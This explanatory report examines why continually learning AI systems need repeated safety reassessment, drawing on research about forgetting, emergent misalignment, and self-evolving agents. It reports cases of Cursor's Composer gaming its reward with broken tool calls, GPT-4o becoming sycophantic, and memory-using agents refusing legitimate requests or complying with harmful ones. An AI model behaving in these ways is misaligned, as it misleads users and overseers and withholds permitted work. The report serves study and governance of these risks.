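# What makes a continually learning AI system riskier after deployment, and how often it should be reassessed

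## What a continually learning system is, and why one approval does not settle its risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) system gets its abilities from training. A developer feeds it examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how an input becomes an output. Most systems stop learning after training, when the developer fixes the parameters, tests the system and releases it. A continually learning system keeps learning from the data it receives in use, so its behaviour keeps changing after release. It may learn one customer's preferences, the layout of an office or the corrections that programmers make to the code it writes.

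Product safety rules rely heavily on checks before sale. A regulator or testing body examines a product, and its approval covers the units customers later buy. If the product keeps learning after that, the approval is based on an earlier version of it. In its 2020 *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”*, the Future of Life Institute, a US-based non-profit that works on the governance of AI and other new technologies, asked the European Commission to require reassessment of such systems, meaning a new safety evaluation while they are in use. It named four variables that should decide how often reassessment happens.

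### A frozen assistant and a learning one

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares two versions of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Developers train the frozen version on code written up to a cutoff date, freeze its weights (the parameters of a neural network), evaluate it and release it. Users then work with the same CodeBot for months. Meanwhile, the developers may collect feedback and train a second version, which they also evaluate before release. A frozen product therefore changes only when developers release a new version, and they evaluate each version first.

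After release, the learning CodeBot's weights change slightly whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By the sixth month, users have a model that no evaluator has examined. Continual learning has commercial appeal because a CodeBot frozen in January has no information about a code library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake in a team's code even after a hundred corrections.

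The boundary of "continual learning" is less settled than CodeBot suggests. Oxford AIGI reserves the term for systems whose weights change, which excludes a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The Future of Life Institute counted any system that learns after release, including from periodic batches of data. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) includes memory and even learning within a single conversation, but excludes a developer's ordinary new versions and one-off retraining by a user. The wider definition seems more useful to an assessor, who needs to know whether the system people use still behaves like the one that passed the test. A stored note can change how it behaves, as can a change to its weights.

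### Context, store and parameters

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort in-field learning, the learning that happens after deployment, by where it takes place.

In-context learning happens inside the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Earlier turns of a conversation stay in the window and shape the next answer, but the window empties when the session ends.

In storage-based learning, the system writes information to an external store, such as a file of notes about the user, and reads it in later sessions. Its parameters do not change.

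Parameter-based learning alters the parameters themselves in response to experience.

Suppose a veterinary practice uses an assistant to draft letters to pet owners. On Monday the receptionist tells it to give doses in millilitres and never to quote prices. The table shows what remains of that instruction.

| Type of assistant | Later in Monday's conversation | In a new conversation on Tuesday | At another practice |
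|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Learns in context | The instruction | Nothing | Nothing |
| Learns in a store | The instruction | A note, which the assistant can retrieve | Nothing, unless the practices share a store |
| Learns in its parameters | A tendency, once the update has run | The same tendency, with no note to read | The same tendency, if both practices use one shared model |

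"Frozen" has a stricter meaning in this scheme than in everyday usage. A frozen system treats each query on its own, so an ordinary chatbot with fixed weights already counts as learning during a conversation. Real products also combine the mechanisms. For example, an assistant that learns in its parameters will usually have a context window and a store as well.

The types differ in how easily someone can undo the learning. If the practice changes its mind about prices, it can find the note and delete it. According to Oxford AIGI, nobody can yet reliably remove a pattern learned in the weights, because it has no single location in the model.

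### What a test at release measures

A snapshot test evaluates a system at one moment. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a notation that makes its limits precise. Let z be the system's internal state, which includes its weights, its memories, the conversation so far and anything else it carries forward. The system's answer to an input x is a random draw from a probability distribution, p(· | z, x), which depends on both the state and the input. A test at release, when the state is z₀, records the system's answers to a selection of inputs, so it estimates p(· | z₀, x) for those inputs.

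Applying that estimate to a customer six months later also assumes that all users interact with the same system at all times. This is true of a frozen system by definition, because z always equals z₀. In a learning system z changes, so the same question can get different answers from one week to the next or from one user to another.

Nobody can usefully inspect z directly, because it has too many dimensions and most of them don't correspond to any recognisable behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing a dangerous request). Both may change as the system learns. The path they follow is the system's behavioural trajectory, and a snapshot test measures one point on it.

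Before release, evaluators hold long conversations with the model, give it tasks to carry out with tools, attack it as a hostile user would (red-teaming) and examine variants without the usual safety training. These tests cover some in-context learning but reveal much less about what a system learns over months of separate sessions. Monitoring after release only partly fills this gap, because developers calibrate their monitors on the released version. A filter tuned to that version's written reasoning may raise false alarms about inputs that the system has since learned to handle, or miss a kind of failure that did not exist when the developer built the filter.

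Outside scrutiny also happens mostly around the release date. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that this scrutiny depends on companies voluntarily working with third-party evaluators before deployment, and that the testing windows are short.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider retesting after every update ideal but infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user, because both the tasks and the versions to test multiply. They propose that evaluators instead run a system through long simulated histories before release and use the results to forecast how deployed copies will change. Oxford AIGI raises another difficulty with repeated testing, which is that a system that learns from everything it encounters also learns from the tests, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer. A middle option between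 testing once and testing after every update is to reassess at intervals, which requires deciding how long those intervals should be.

### The 2020 proposal

The European Commission had raised the matter itself. Its White Paper on AI, which it put out for consultation in February 2020, acknowledged that some systems learn from experience and might need repeated assessment over their lifetime. The Future of Life Institute turned that remark into a procedure. The producer of a continually learning system would resubmit it for conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. Officials would fix the date of the second assessment during the first, the date of the third during the second, and so on. The institute wanted no uniform interval, because it expected officials to face "a multitude of highly specific variables" that make one system likelier than another to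 evolve in risky ways. It named four:

- how much new data the system takes in, and how much it learns, where people use it;
- how closely that environment resembles the one in which the developer trained it;
- whether there is reason to expect people to manipulate it with adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a system err) or to put it to malicious use;
- whether recent safety research has raised new concerns about techniques that used to count as the state of the art.

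The institute left the list open, attached no weights to the variables and offered no sample interval. Two systems could score alike on all four variables and still deserve different treatment, because none of them measures how much harm a failure would do. A learning system that recommends songs may change faster than one that controls a ventilator, but its failures would probably do less harm. The institute addresses severity elsewhere in its comments, where it recommends that the Commission replace its division between high-risk and other systems with several tiers.

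Besides scheduled reassessments, the plan would require producers to monitor their products in use by testing them frequently, reading new safety research and giving customers a way to report malfunctions. For products whose copies learn separately, the institute suggested that such reports could prompt a wider resubmission. This is an example of what the field now commonly calls a trigger, an event or measured threshold that requires reassessment before the next scheduled date.

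Others who wanted strict rules did not call for repeated approval. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) argued for an external assessment by an independent testing centre before release, with additional market surveillance afterwards for software updates and for systems that keep learning. Surveillance relies on an authority to find something wrong with a product on sale, whereas the institute's scheme requires the producer to show again, by a set date, that the product is still acceptable. Two members of that group, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, returned to the problem six years later in a paper with Pacchiardi and Paskov, as did Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute.

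### One shared model or many separate ones

The Future of Life Institute also distinguished two arrangements that call for different kinds of reassessment. In centralised learning, updates go into one shared model that serves all users. The institute's example is a voice assistant from a Company X. It learns from speech supplied by every device in every home, but the learning takes place in a single networked model that Company X can observe as it changes.

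In decentralised learning, each copy learns for itself, and the copies diverge. One example is an office cleaning robot from a Company Y. All the robots leave the factory with similar training, but a customer may then keep its robot off the network for privacy or security. That robot goes on learning the office's floor plan and habits, including how long to leave a half-full coffee cup before clearing it away. Company Y sees little of what the robot learns unless the customer allows it, and the institute admitted that nobody had solved the problem of auditing such scattered copies.

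Where learning happens, among the three possible places, only partly determines whether it is individual or shared. In-context learning naturally belongs to the individual user. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, a store or a set of parameters can be individual or shared, since a company may keep a separate memory for each customer or pool them all. If the model is shared, there is only one to test, but an error in it reaches every user.

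### What learns in use in late 2026

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in 2020 that continually learning products were "not particularly common". Under the wide definition, they are now common. Every mainstream chat assistant uses in-context learning, and the largest consumer products now also use storage-based learning.

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, at first as a list of details saved in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember something. A year later, it added a background process that draws on past chats without any such request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) announced a system that relies on this process and is intended for hundreds of millions of users. The system combines material from many conversations and revises the result over time, so a trip planned for July is remembered in August as one the user has taken. According to OpenAI's *Memory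 in ChatGPT*, the memory may also draw on files and connected services such as Gmail, so text from people other than the user can enter the memory.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has memory on by default for individual accounts and off by default for organisations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The topics Claude saves during a conversation carry over into Cowork, where users give it whole tasks. Both companies offer a type of chat that adds nothing to memory.

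Erasing what an ordinary chat leaves behind takes more care than the veterinary example implied. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Claude's older memory system removed a conversation's content from memory when the user deleted the conversation, but the current one keeps the memory until the user deletes it separately. The memory summary that OpenAI shows users may also omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so an assessor who read only that summary could miss part of the state z, even if the weights had not changed.

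Learning in the parameters is rarer, and the best-documented cases come from Cursor, a maker of coding tools that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has acquired (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore encourages the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next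 step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real sessions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result before release.

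Even so, the training taught Composer two unwanted behaviours. The system at first discarded failed tool calls from the training data, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the change in editing, and they adjusted the reward to stop it. They regard real users as a check on such behaviour, because people trying to get work done will not tolerate a model that merely scores well. That is plausible for faults that annoy users, but users are a weaker safeguard when they like the result and someone else is harmed.

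Composer clearly counts as a continually learning system under the institute's definition, since it learns in batches from live use. Whether it meets the narrower definition of Pacchiardi and colleagues is arguable, because they exclude new versions from a provider. A sceptic could call Composer a frozen product with a very fast release schedule, since every version has fixed weights and passes an evaluation before customers receive it. The pace of releases matters more to a regulator than the label, because Cursor could have replaced a model more than a hundred times by the end of a month-long outside assessment.

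Both Cursor models use centralised learning, though the company is exploring versions for particular organisations. Its practice remains unusual. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most providers of language models released a new model only every few months, and in January 2026 Oxford AIGI judged that continual learning of the weights had not arrived at scale for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. What users say can still affect the weights, but more slowly. For example, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user turns off the setting that allows this.

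### The system, its surroundings and what people know

An approval is a judgement about a particular system in particular surroundings, based on the evidence available at the time. The system, its surroundings and the available evidence can each change independently.

Over a year in one office, the cleaning robot learns to leave cups standing longer and to avoid a corridor where people complained about it, so the system itself has changed. Its owner then moves it to a nursery, where small children sit on the floor. The robot is the same on its first morning there as it was the night before, but its surroundings have changed. Some weeks later, a research group shows that the type of vision model inside the robot misjudges the distance to glass. This finding weakens the case for trusting the robot, even though neither the robot nor the nursery has changed.

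The institute's four variables act through these changes. The amount of learning affects the system itself. Mismatch with the training environment starts in the system's surroundings, as do manipulation and malicious use. These problems largely stay outside a frozen product, since an adversarial example may fool it without changing it. But they can change a product that keeps learning, because unfamiliar data can reshape its parameters and an attacker can plant false feedback whose effects outlast the attack. New research changes only what people know about the system and its surroundings.

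Frozen systems therefore need reassessment too, whenever their surroundings change or research exposes a flaw. With continual learning, the system itself also changes, and trouble in its surroundings can have lasting effects on it. The work of reassessment depends on what has changed. After a year of learning in the same office, an assessor can run the original tests again and compare the results. After the move to the nursery, the original tests may be the wrong ones, since nobody designed them for toddlers. After the finding about glass, the assessor needs a test that did not exist at the time of approval.

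The timing of some changes is also easier to predict than that of others. Learning accumulates with use, so officials have some basis for estimating when a system will have changed enough to need reassessment. An owner knows when a robot moves to a different building and can report it. A research finding arrives without notice, perhaps the week after an assessment, so no interval chosen in advance can allow for it.

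## How the amount of learning in use changes a system's behaviour

The first of the institute's four variables is how much a system learns in use. An assessor could measure this in several ways. Following a single update helps show which measures are a useful guide to risk.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose the veterinary practice's assistant learns by updating its parameters. On Monday the receptionist deletes a price from a letter the assistant drafted and sends the rest. The draft and the corrected letter go into a log. A filter then discards unsuitable records, such as letters containing an owner's bank details. Next, a scoring rule scores each remaining record. It may treat the corrected letter as the right answer, or give a positive reward to drafts that people send and a negative one to drafts they reject. Finally, a training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring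 outputs more likely.

The last step usually follows a rule called gradient descent. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, write it as

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; B)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and B for a batch of records. The loss, L, measures how far the model's outputs on that batch are from the desired ones. Its gradient, ∇L, has one entry for each parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Subtracting the gradient moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. Reinforcement learning builds the loss from rewards, but the step has the same form.

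The formula does not limit the change to letters. The parameters that led the assistant to put a price in a letter also help produce its answer when an owner asks what a vaccination costs. After enough corrections to its letters, the assistant may start avoiding that question, although nobody corrected an answer to it.

An assistant that learns in a store goes through similar stages but ends up with an unchanged model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the cycle for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. After each task the agent condenses what it did, and the feedback it got, into a short entry in its memory, M. When a new task x arrives, it retrieves the relevant entries, M(x), and adds them to the input. The output is then

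y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

where π_θ is the model with its original parameters. A stored entry therefore changes behaviour on any later task for which the agent retrieves it. Notes are only one kind of entry. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, counts workflow rules, skills and shared files as well, provided they outlast the event that produced them and can affect later actions.

### Why new learning can overwrite old

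A short calculation shows how an update can damage something that the model already did well. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new records, and g_old the gradient of the loss on an older task, such as declining to prescribe for an animal that no vet has examined. For a small step, the loss on the older task changes by roughly

−η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. In a toy model with two parameters, where g_new = (3, −2), g_old = (−1, 2) and η = 0.01, the dot product is −3 − 4 = −7, so the loss on the older task rises by 0.01 × 7 = 0.07. The loss on the new records falls by 0.01 × (9 + 4) = 0.13. Only the improvement appears in the training loss, because the batch contains no examples of the older task.

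Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedies are to mix old examples into each batch or to penalise changes to parameters that matter for earlier tasks. When the product is positive, learning one task improves the other. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that including computer code in a model's original training data improves its reasoning in ordinary language.

Adding a note to a store does not erase earlier notes, but an agent that rewrites or summarises its memory can lose information. In an experiment described below, agents kept information but lost the record of when it applied.

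### Four ways to measure the amount

"How much the system has learned" could mean any of four quantities.

| Measure | What an assessor records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records seen | Interactions that entered training or memory | What they contained, and whether the system already behaved as they required |
| Number of updates | How often the parameters or the store changed | The size and direction of each change |
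| Distance moved in parameters | The gap between the current parameters and the released ones, ‖θₜ − θ₀‖ | The direction of the movement, and everything learned in a store |
| Change on fixed behavioural tests | The difference between today's results and those at release | Behaviour outside the tests, and faults that no test question brings out |

A company can read the first two measures directly from its logs, but the third requires access to the weights. Two changes that move the weights the same distance can do very different amounts of damage, even though distance looks like a more objective measure than a set of test questions.

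Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured this by first working out which way "dangerous" lies. They trained a copy of a model on harmful examples and took the difference between its parameters and the original ones as a danger direction, V. At each training step t they then calculated how far the model had moved that way:

p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V/‖V‖⟩

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 5,000 harmless instructions with answers. As p rose from 0 to about 6, the model's safety score, assigned by a separate grading model, fell from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell to below 1. Extrapolating from the first stretch would have greatly overestimated the final model's safety.

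### Harmless data and the loss of safety training

The result also illustrates an older finding. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests before release, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can undo some of that training even when the new data contain nothing dangerous. The best-known early demonstration is a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in later research, ordinary general-purpose datasets partly removed models' safeguards, and examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm.

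*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety training as a case of catastrophic forgetting. Two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, became more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, classifying short texts by sentiment, or code. Mixing harmful examples into the data made the problem worse. The paper adapts continual-learning methods to protect the safety training.

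But the effect is not always large. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on ordinary instructions, then had a judge model rate their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The models averaged 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00 on one standard set of requests, and between 1.08 and 1.69 on two others. Together with the collapse of Qwen3-8B, these results suggest that "harmless data" is too broad a category to base a risk estimate on. The two experiments used different models, datasets and scoring methods, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most.

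All of these are one-off fine-tuning runs on data that researchers picked. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat such runs as analogues of what might happen in continual learning, which seems right. A deployed system learns from messier data over a longer period, but its developer can filter the data and intervene while it learns.

### Emergent misalignment

Forgetting would explain why a model refuses less, but it less easily explains why a model starts volunteering harmful ideas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advising users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

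Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate of about 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and a second copy on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning in general. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one of the two.

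Schreiber and Goldstein also saved the open models at intervals during training, which gives something close to a dose-response curve. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the insecure coding skill. After that, its alignment fell sharply. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of the skill. In these cases, the harm came from continuing to train after the model had little left to learn, and a count of records would not show when that point was reached.

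The reassuring pattern did not hold for every subject. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 scored worse on the alignment test, and the decline started about 39% of the way through training. No stopping point both preserved 90% of the skill and avoided the decline, partly because reckless advice to patients is already close to what the test measures. Early stopping may also hide the problem without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an appendix of the same study in which stopping early removed the problem from one model but only suppressed it in another.

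Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, held the training procedure constant and varied the model and the data. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

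Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so that a model that goes from deceptive answers half the time to three quarters of the time has used up half the room it had to get worse, and scores 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The same course of training therefore did serious damage to one model and practically none to another. Both extremes come with a qualification. Ministral also lost general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of Qwen's unusual architecture to change it much.

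The two studies differ on whether larger models are riskier. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment after training on insecure code only in models above 200 billion parameters, and they recommend treating size as a risk factor. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment, and they saw large shifts in behaviour in much smaller models. Both results can be correct, because Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters and used datasets that covered much more than code. Even so, the shifts in smaller models rule out exempting a model just because it is small.

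Domingues and colleagues also show that a fixed set of tests can miss changes in particular behaviours. They gave their fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original research. The score correlated fairly well with the overall size of the change (a rank correlation of 0.84) but did not reliably show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, although their Δ for discrimination was 0.18.

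Researchers still disagree about why training on a narrow task can cause misalignment elsewhere. One explanation reviewed in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) is that a general tendency to misbehave is a simpler and more stable solution for the training process than a tendency to misbehave only in code. Other explanations are that models pack many features into the same internal space, or that they absorb characters from the original training text. The cause matters to anyone who wants a model to learn the task without the wider misalignment, and attempts to do this have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried a variety of learning schedules and found no strong run in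 which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

### Agents that train themselves or build up memories

The training data in those experiments contained deliberate faults. Self-evolving agents, which revise their own parameters, memories or tools as they work, are closer to a product that learns from ordinary use. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm in such agents that nobody had deliberately introduced.

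In one experiment, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model generated coding problems and trained on their own attempts to solve them. Training ran for 200 steps, and the researchers tested the models on harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout. One of the two was a base model, which had not had the usual training as an assistant and so had less safety behaviour to lose.

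Memory alone produced a larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of real software bugs and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights did not change, so the third measure in the table above would have been zero.

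Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. The likely cause, recorded in the logs, was an unreasonable refund that the agent granted between rounds 50 and 60 and that received a high rating. The agent then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single simulation, and ten queries is a very small test. But it is plausible that one record could have a lasting effect on the agent's behaviour in this way, and the tests in the first 50 rounds showed no sign of the change.

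Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in agents that were built on seven models and stored experience from harmless tasks in a simulated household or on the web. They measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions. In the household, this rate rose steeply at first and then levelled off, and it did not return to its starting level for any model. Safety declined further in longer runs of more than 800 steps, so the plateau may not last.

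In the cases examined where stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the usual reason was that the entries described how to get things done but not when to stop. In 26.5% of such cases with GPT-4o in the household setting, however, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. Some of the apparent decline in safety is therefore an increase in competence, which is no less harmful but needs a different remedy.

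The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes decay in such agents as building up unnoticed until they collapse. The customer-service agent followed this pattern, as did the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which is not an agent. But the decline under self-training was steady, and the household agents deteriorated mostly early on. Because no single curve covers these cases, it is hard to set a reassessment date by counting updates.

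*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to link failures to learning. This benchmark uses a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional person's email, calendar, health and financial records. The agent first does a series of ordinary tasks and may revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch off learning and compare the agent's performance on later tasks with that of a copy that never learned.

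In the researchers' headline result, agents that had learned failed 43.9% of the safety tests and their twins failed none. This overstates the difference, because the researchers were searching for tasks on which the learning agent failed and the twin did not. Comparing results on all the candidate tasks they tried is fairer. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). These candidates also came from a search for failures, so neither set of results estimates how often such an agent would fail in someone's home.

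In one failure, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when the caller requested it, when it should have removed them by default. Other agents turned an instruction for a single job into a rule for every future job. In the headline set, failures were most common when agents revised their tools and skills (56%, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory), since a flaw in a tool takes effect each time the agent runs it.

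### Volume or content

Several of these experiments don't separate the effect of more experience from the effect of longer input. An agent with a fuller memory has both, and long inputs can degrade a model's performance by themselves. Zhao and colleagues separated the two effects by removing the retrieved experience and padding the agent's standing instructions to the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out.

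| Model | Before learning | With stored experience | With padding of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Padding made little difference, so the content of the entries was responsible. The number of entries in use also mattered. When the researchers let a GPT-4o agent retrieve more entries for each task, it behaved unsafely more often, although every entry was harmless on its own. The relevant number is how many entries the agent uses at one time, which can stay constant while the store grows from hundreds of entries to millions.

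For learning in the parameters, the cleanest comparison keeps the number of examples fixed. Wang, Hu and colleagues used sets of 1,000 harmless examples and varied the share that paired a normal, helpful answer with an innocent question worded so that the model would tend to refuse it. The rest were ordinary. As that share rose from 10% to 100%, the proportion of harmful requests that the model no longer refused rose from 11% to 94%, and most of the increase came after the share passed 70%. An automated check for harmful content flagged none of the examples with questions worded this way.

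The number of records and their apparent harmlessness stayed the same throughout, but the training answers varied in how often they contradicted the model's existing tendency to refuse. An assessor can check for such contradictions by running the released model on a sample of the new training data and measuring how often it refuses requests that the data show it answering. The test has limits, because Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that these contradictions do little damage if the model can learn a narrow rule that accounts for them.

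Ouyang and colleagues varied the quality of the data instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct. They found clear effects on the model's general morals only when more than three quarters of the examples were wrong, and no such effect for code. But they warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety with just 10% wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with those results. The experiment supports the idea that the mix of data matters more than the total amount, but its thresholds are weak evidence.

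The amount of learning is therefore a poor predictor of risk by itself. More learning gives a system more chances to pick up something harmful, and for a given model and kind of data, it often does lead to more harm. This relationship does not hold across different models and kinds of data. The number of updates is still useful for deciding whether to check a system for drift, since a system that has learned nothing cannot have drifted. The check itself requires examining what the system learned from and how it now behaves.

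### Two products that learned from their users

The best-known failure in a commercial product involved a change to the rewards used in training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing bad decisions, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard pre-release tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression.

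This was a new version from a developer, so it falls outside the narrower definitions of continual learning, but it is relevant because the training signal came from live use. People tend to like agreement, so a model that trains on their approval will learn to agree with them, whether or not the volume of data is large. The episode also shows the weakness of the fourth measure, since a model can pass every test on the list and still have changed in a way the tests don't cover.

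Cursor's coding model, Composer, began making broken tool calls because of a fault in the filter, at the second stage of the update. The harmful lesson came from failed calls that the filter threw away, so counting the records that reached training would have been particularly misleading. Cursor releases new versions so often that either a faulty reward or its correction could reach customers the same day.

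Some side effects are harmless. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that brought up goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style. Such cases are still useful evidence because they arise in the same way as dangerous ones, from learning that spreads beyond its target, and people notice them easily.

### When more learning helps, and what freezing costs

Training also created the safeguards that these experiments weaken. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to prefer safe answers and used this to build a safety direction alongside their danger direction. The model became safer as they moved its parameters further along the safety direction. Developers can use the gradient formula equally well to teach a model caution.

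In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents both harmful and harmless tasks and let them store their actions in memory. Agents that stored only successful harmful actions became steadily less safe. Agents that stored refusals, even alongside harmful actions, largely avoided this decline, but they also began refusing legitimate requests and completed fewer harmless tasks. An assessor who tested only for dangerous behaviour would have recorded an improvement and missed both problems.

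Repairing a system after its behaviour has changed has been less effective. Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models a short course of safety training, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. For the coding agent with the memory of past strategies, they added an instruction to treat the memories as references and not as rules. The agent then refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but far below the original 99.4%. Deleting the memory would presumably have restored the old behaviour, but the agent would have lost everything useful in it.

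The main argument against simply forbidding products to learn is that they would complete fewer tasks. In the tests behind the main result of Das and colleagues, agents that had learned completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins that had not. A ban on updates would also leave existing safety faults in place. Across the wider set of candidate tasks, the twins failed 833 safety tests without having learned anything, and a ban would have left all of those faults uncorrected.

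## How small updates that each pass a test can add up

Developers can also let a product learn but test each update and keep only those that pass, as Cursor does with Composer. This catches many bad updates, but a product can still get worse over a series of updates that have all passed. The test may allow small losses, which accumulate. It may also occasionally pass an update it should have rejected, which is likely to happen at least once if the test runs often.

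### Small losses that the test allows

Suppose the veterinary practice's assistant also sorts incoming messages and recognises 90% of the urgent ones. Its developer accepts a new version if it is at most one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. The first update can lower the rate to 89%, the second to 88% and the tenth to 80%. The assistant would then miss twice as many urgent messages as it did at first, even though every update passed the developer's test.

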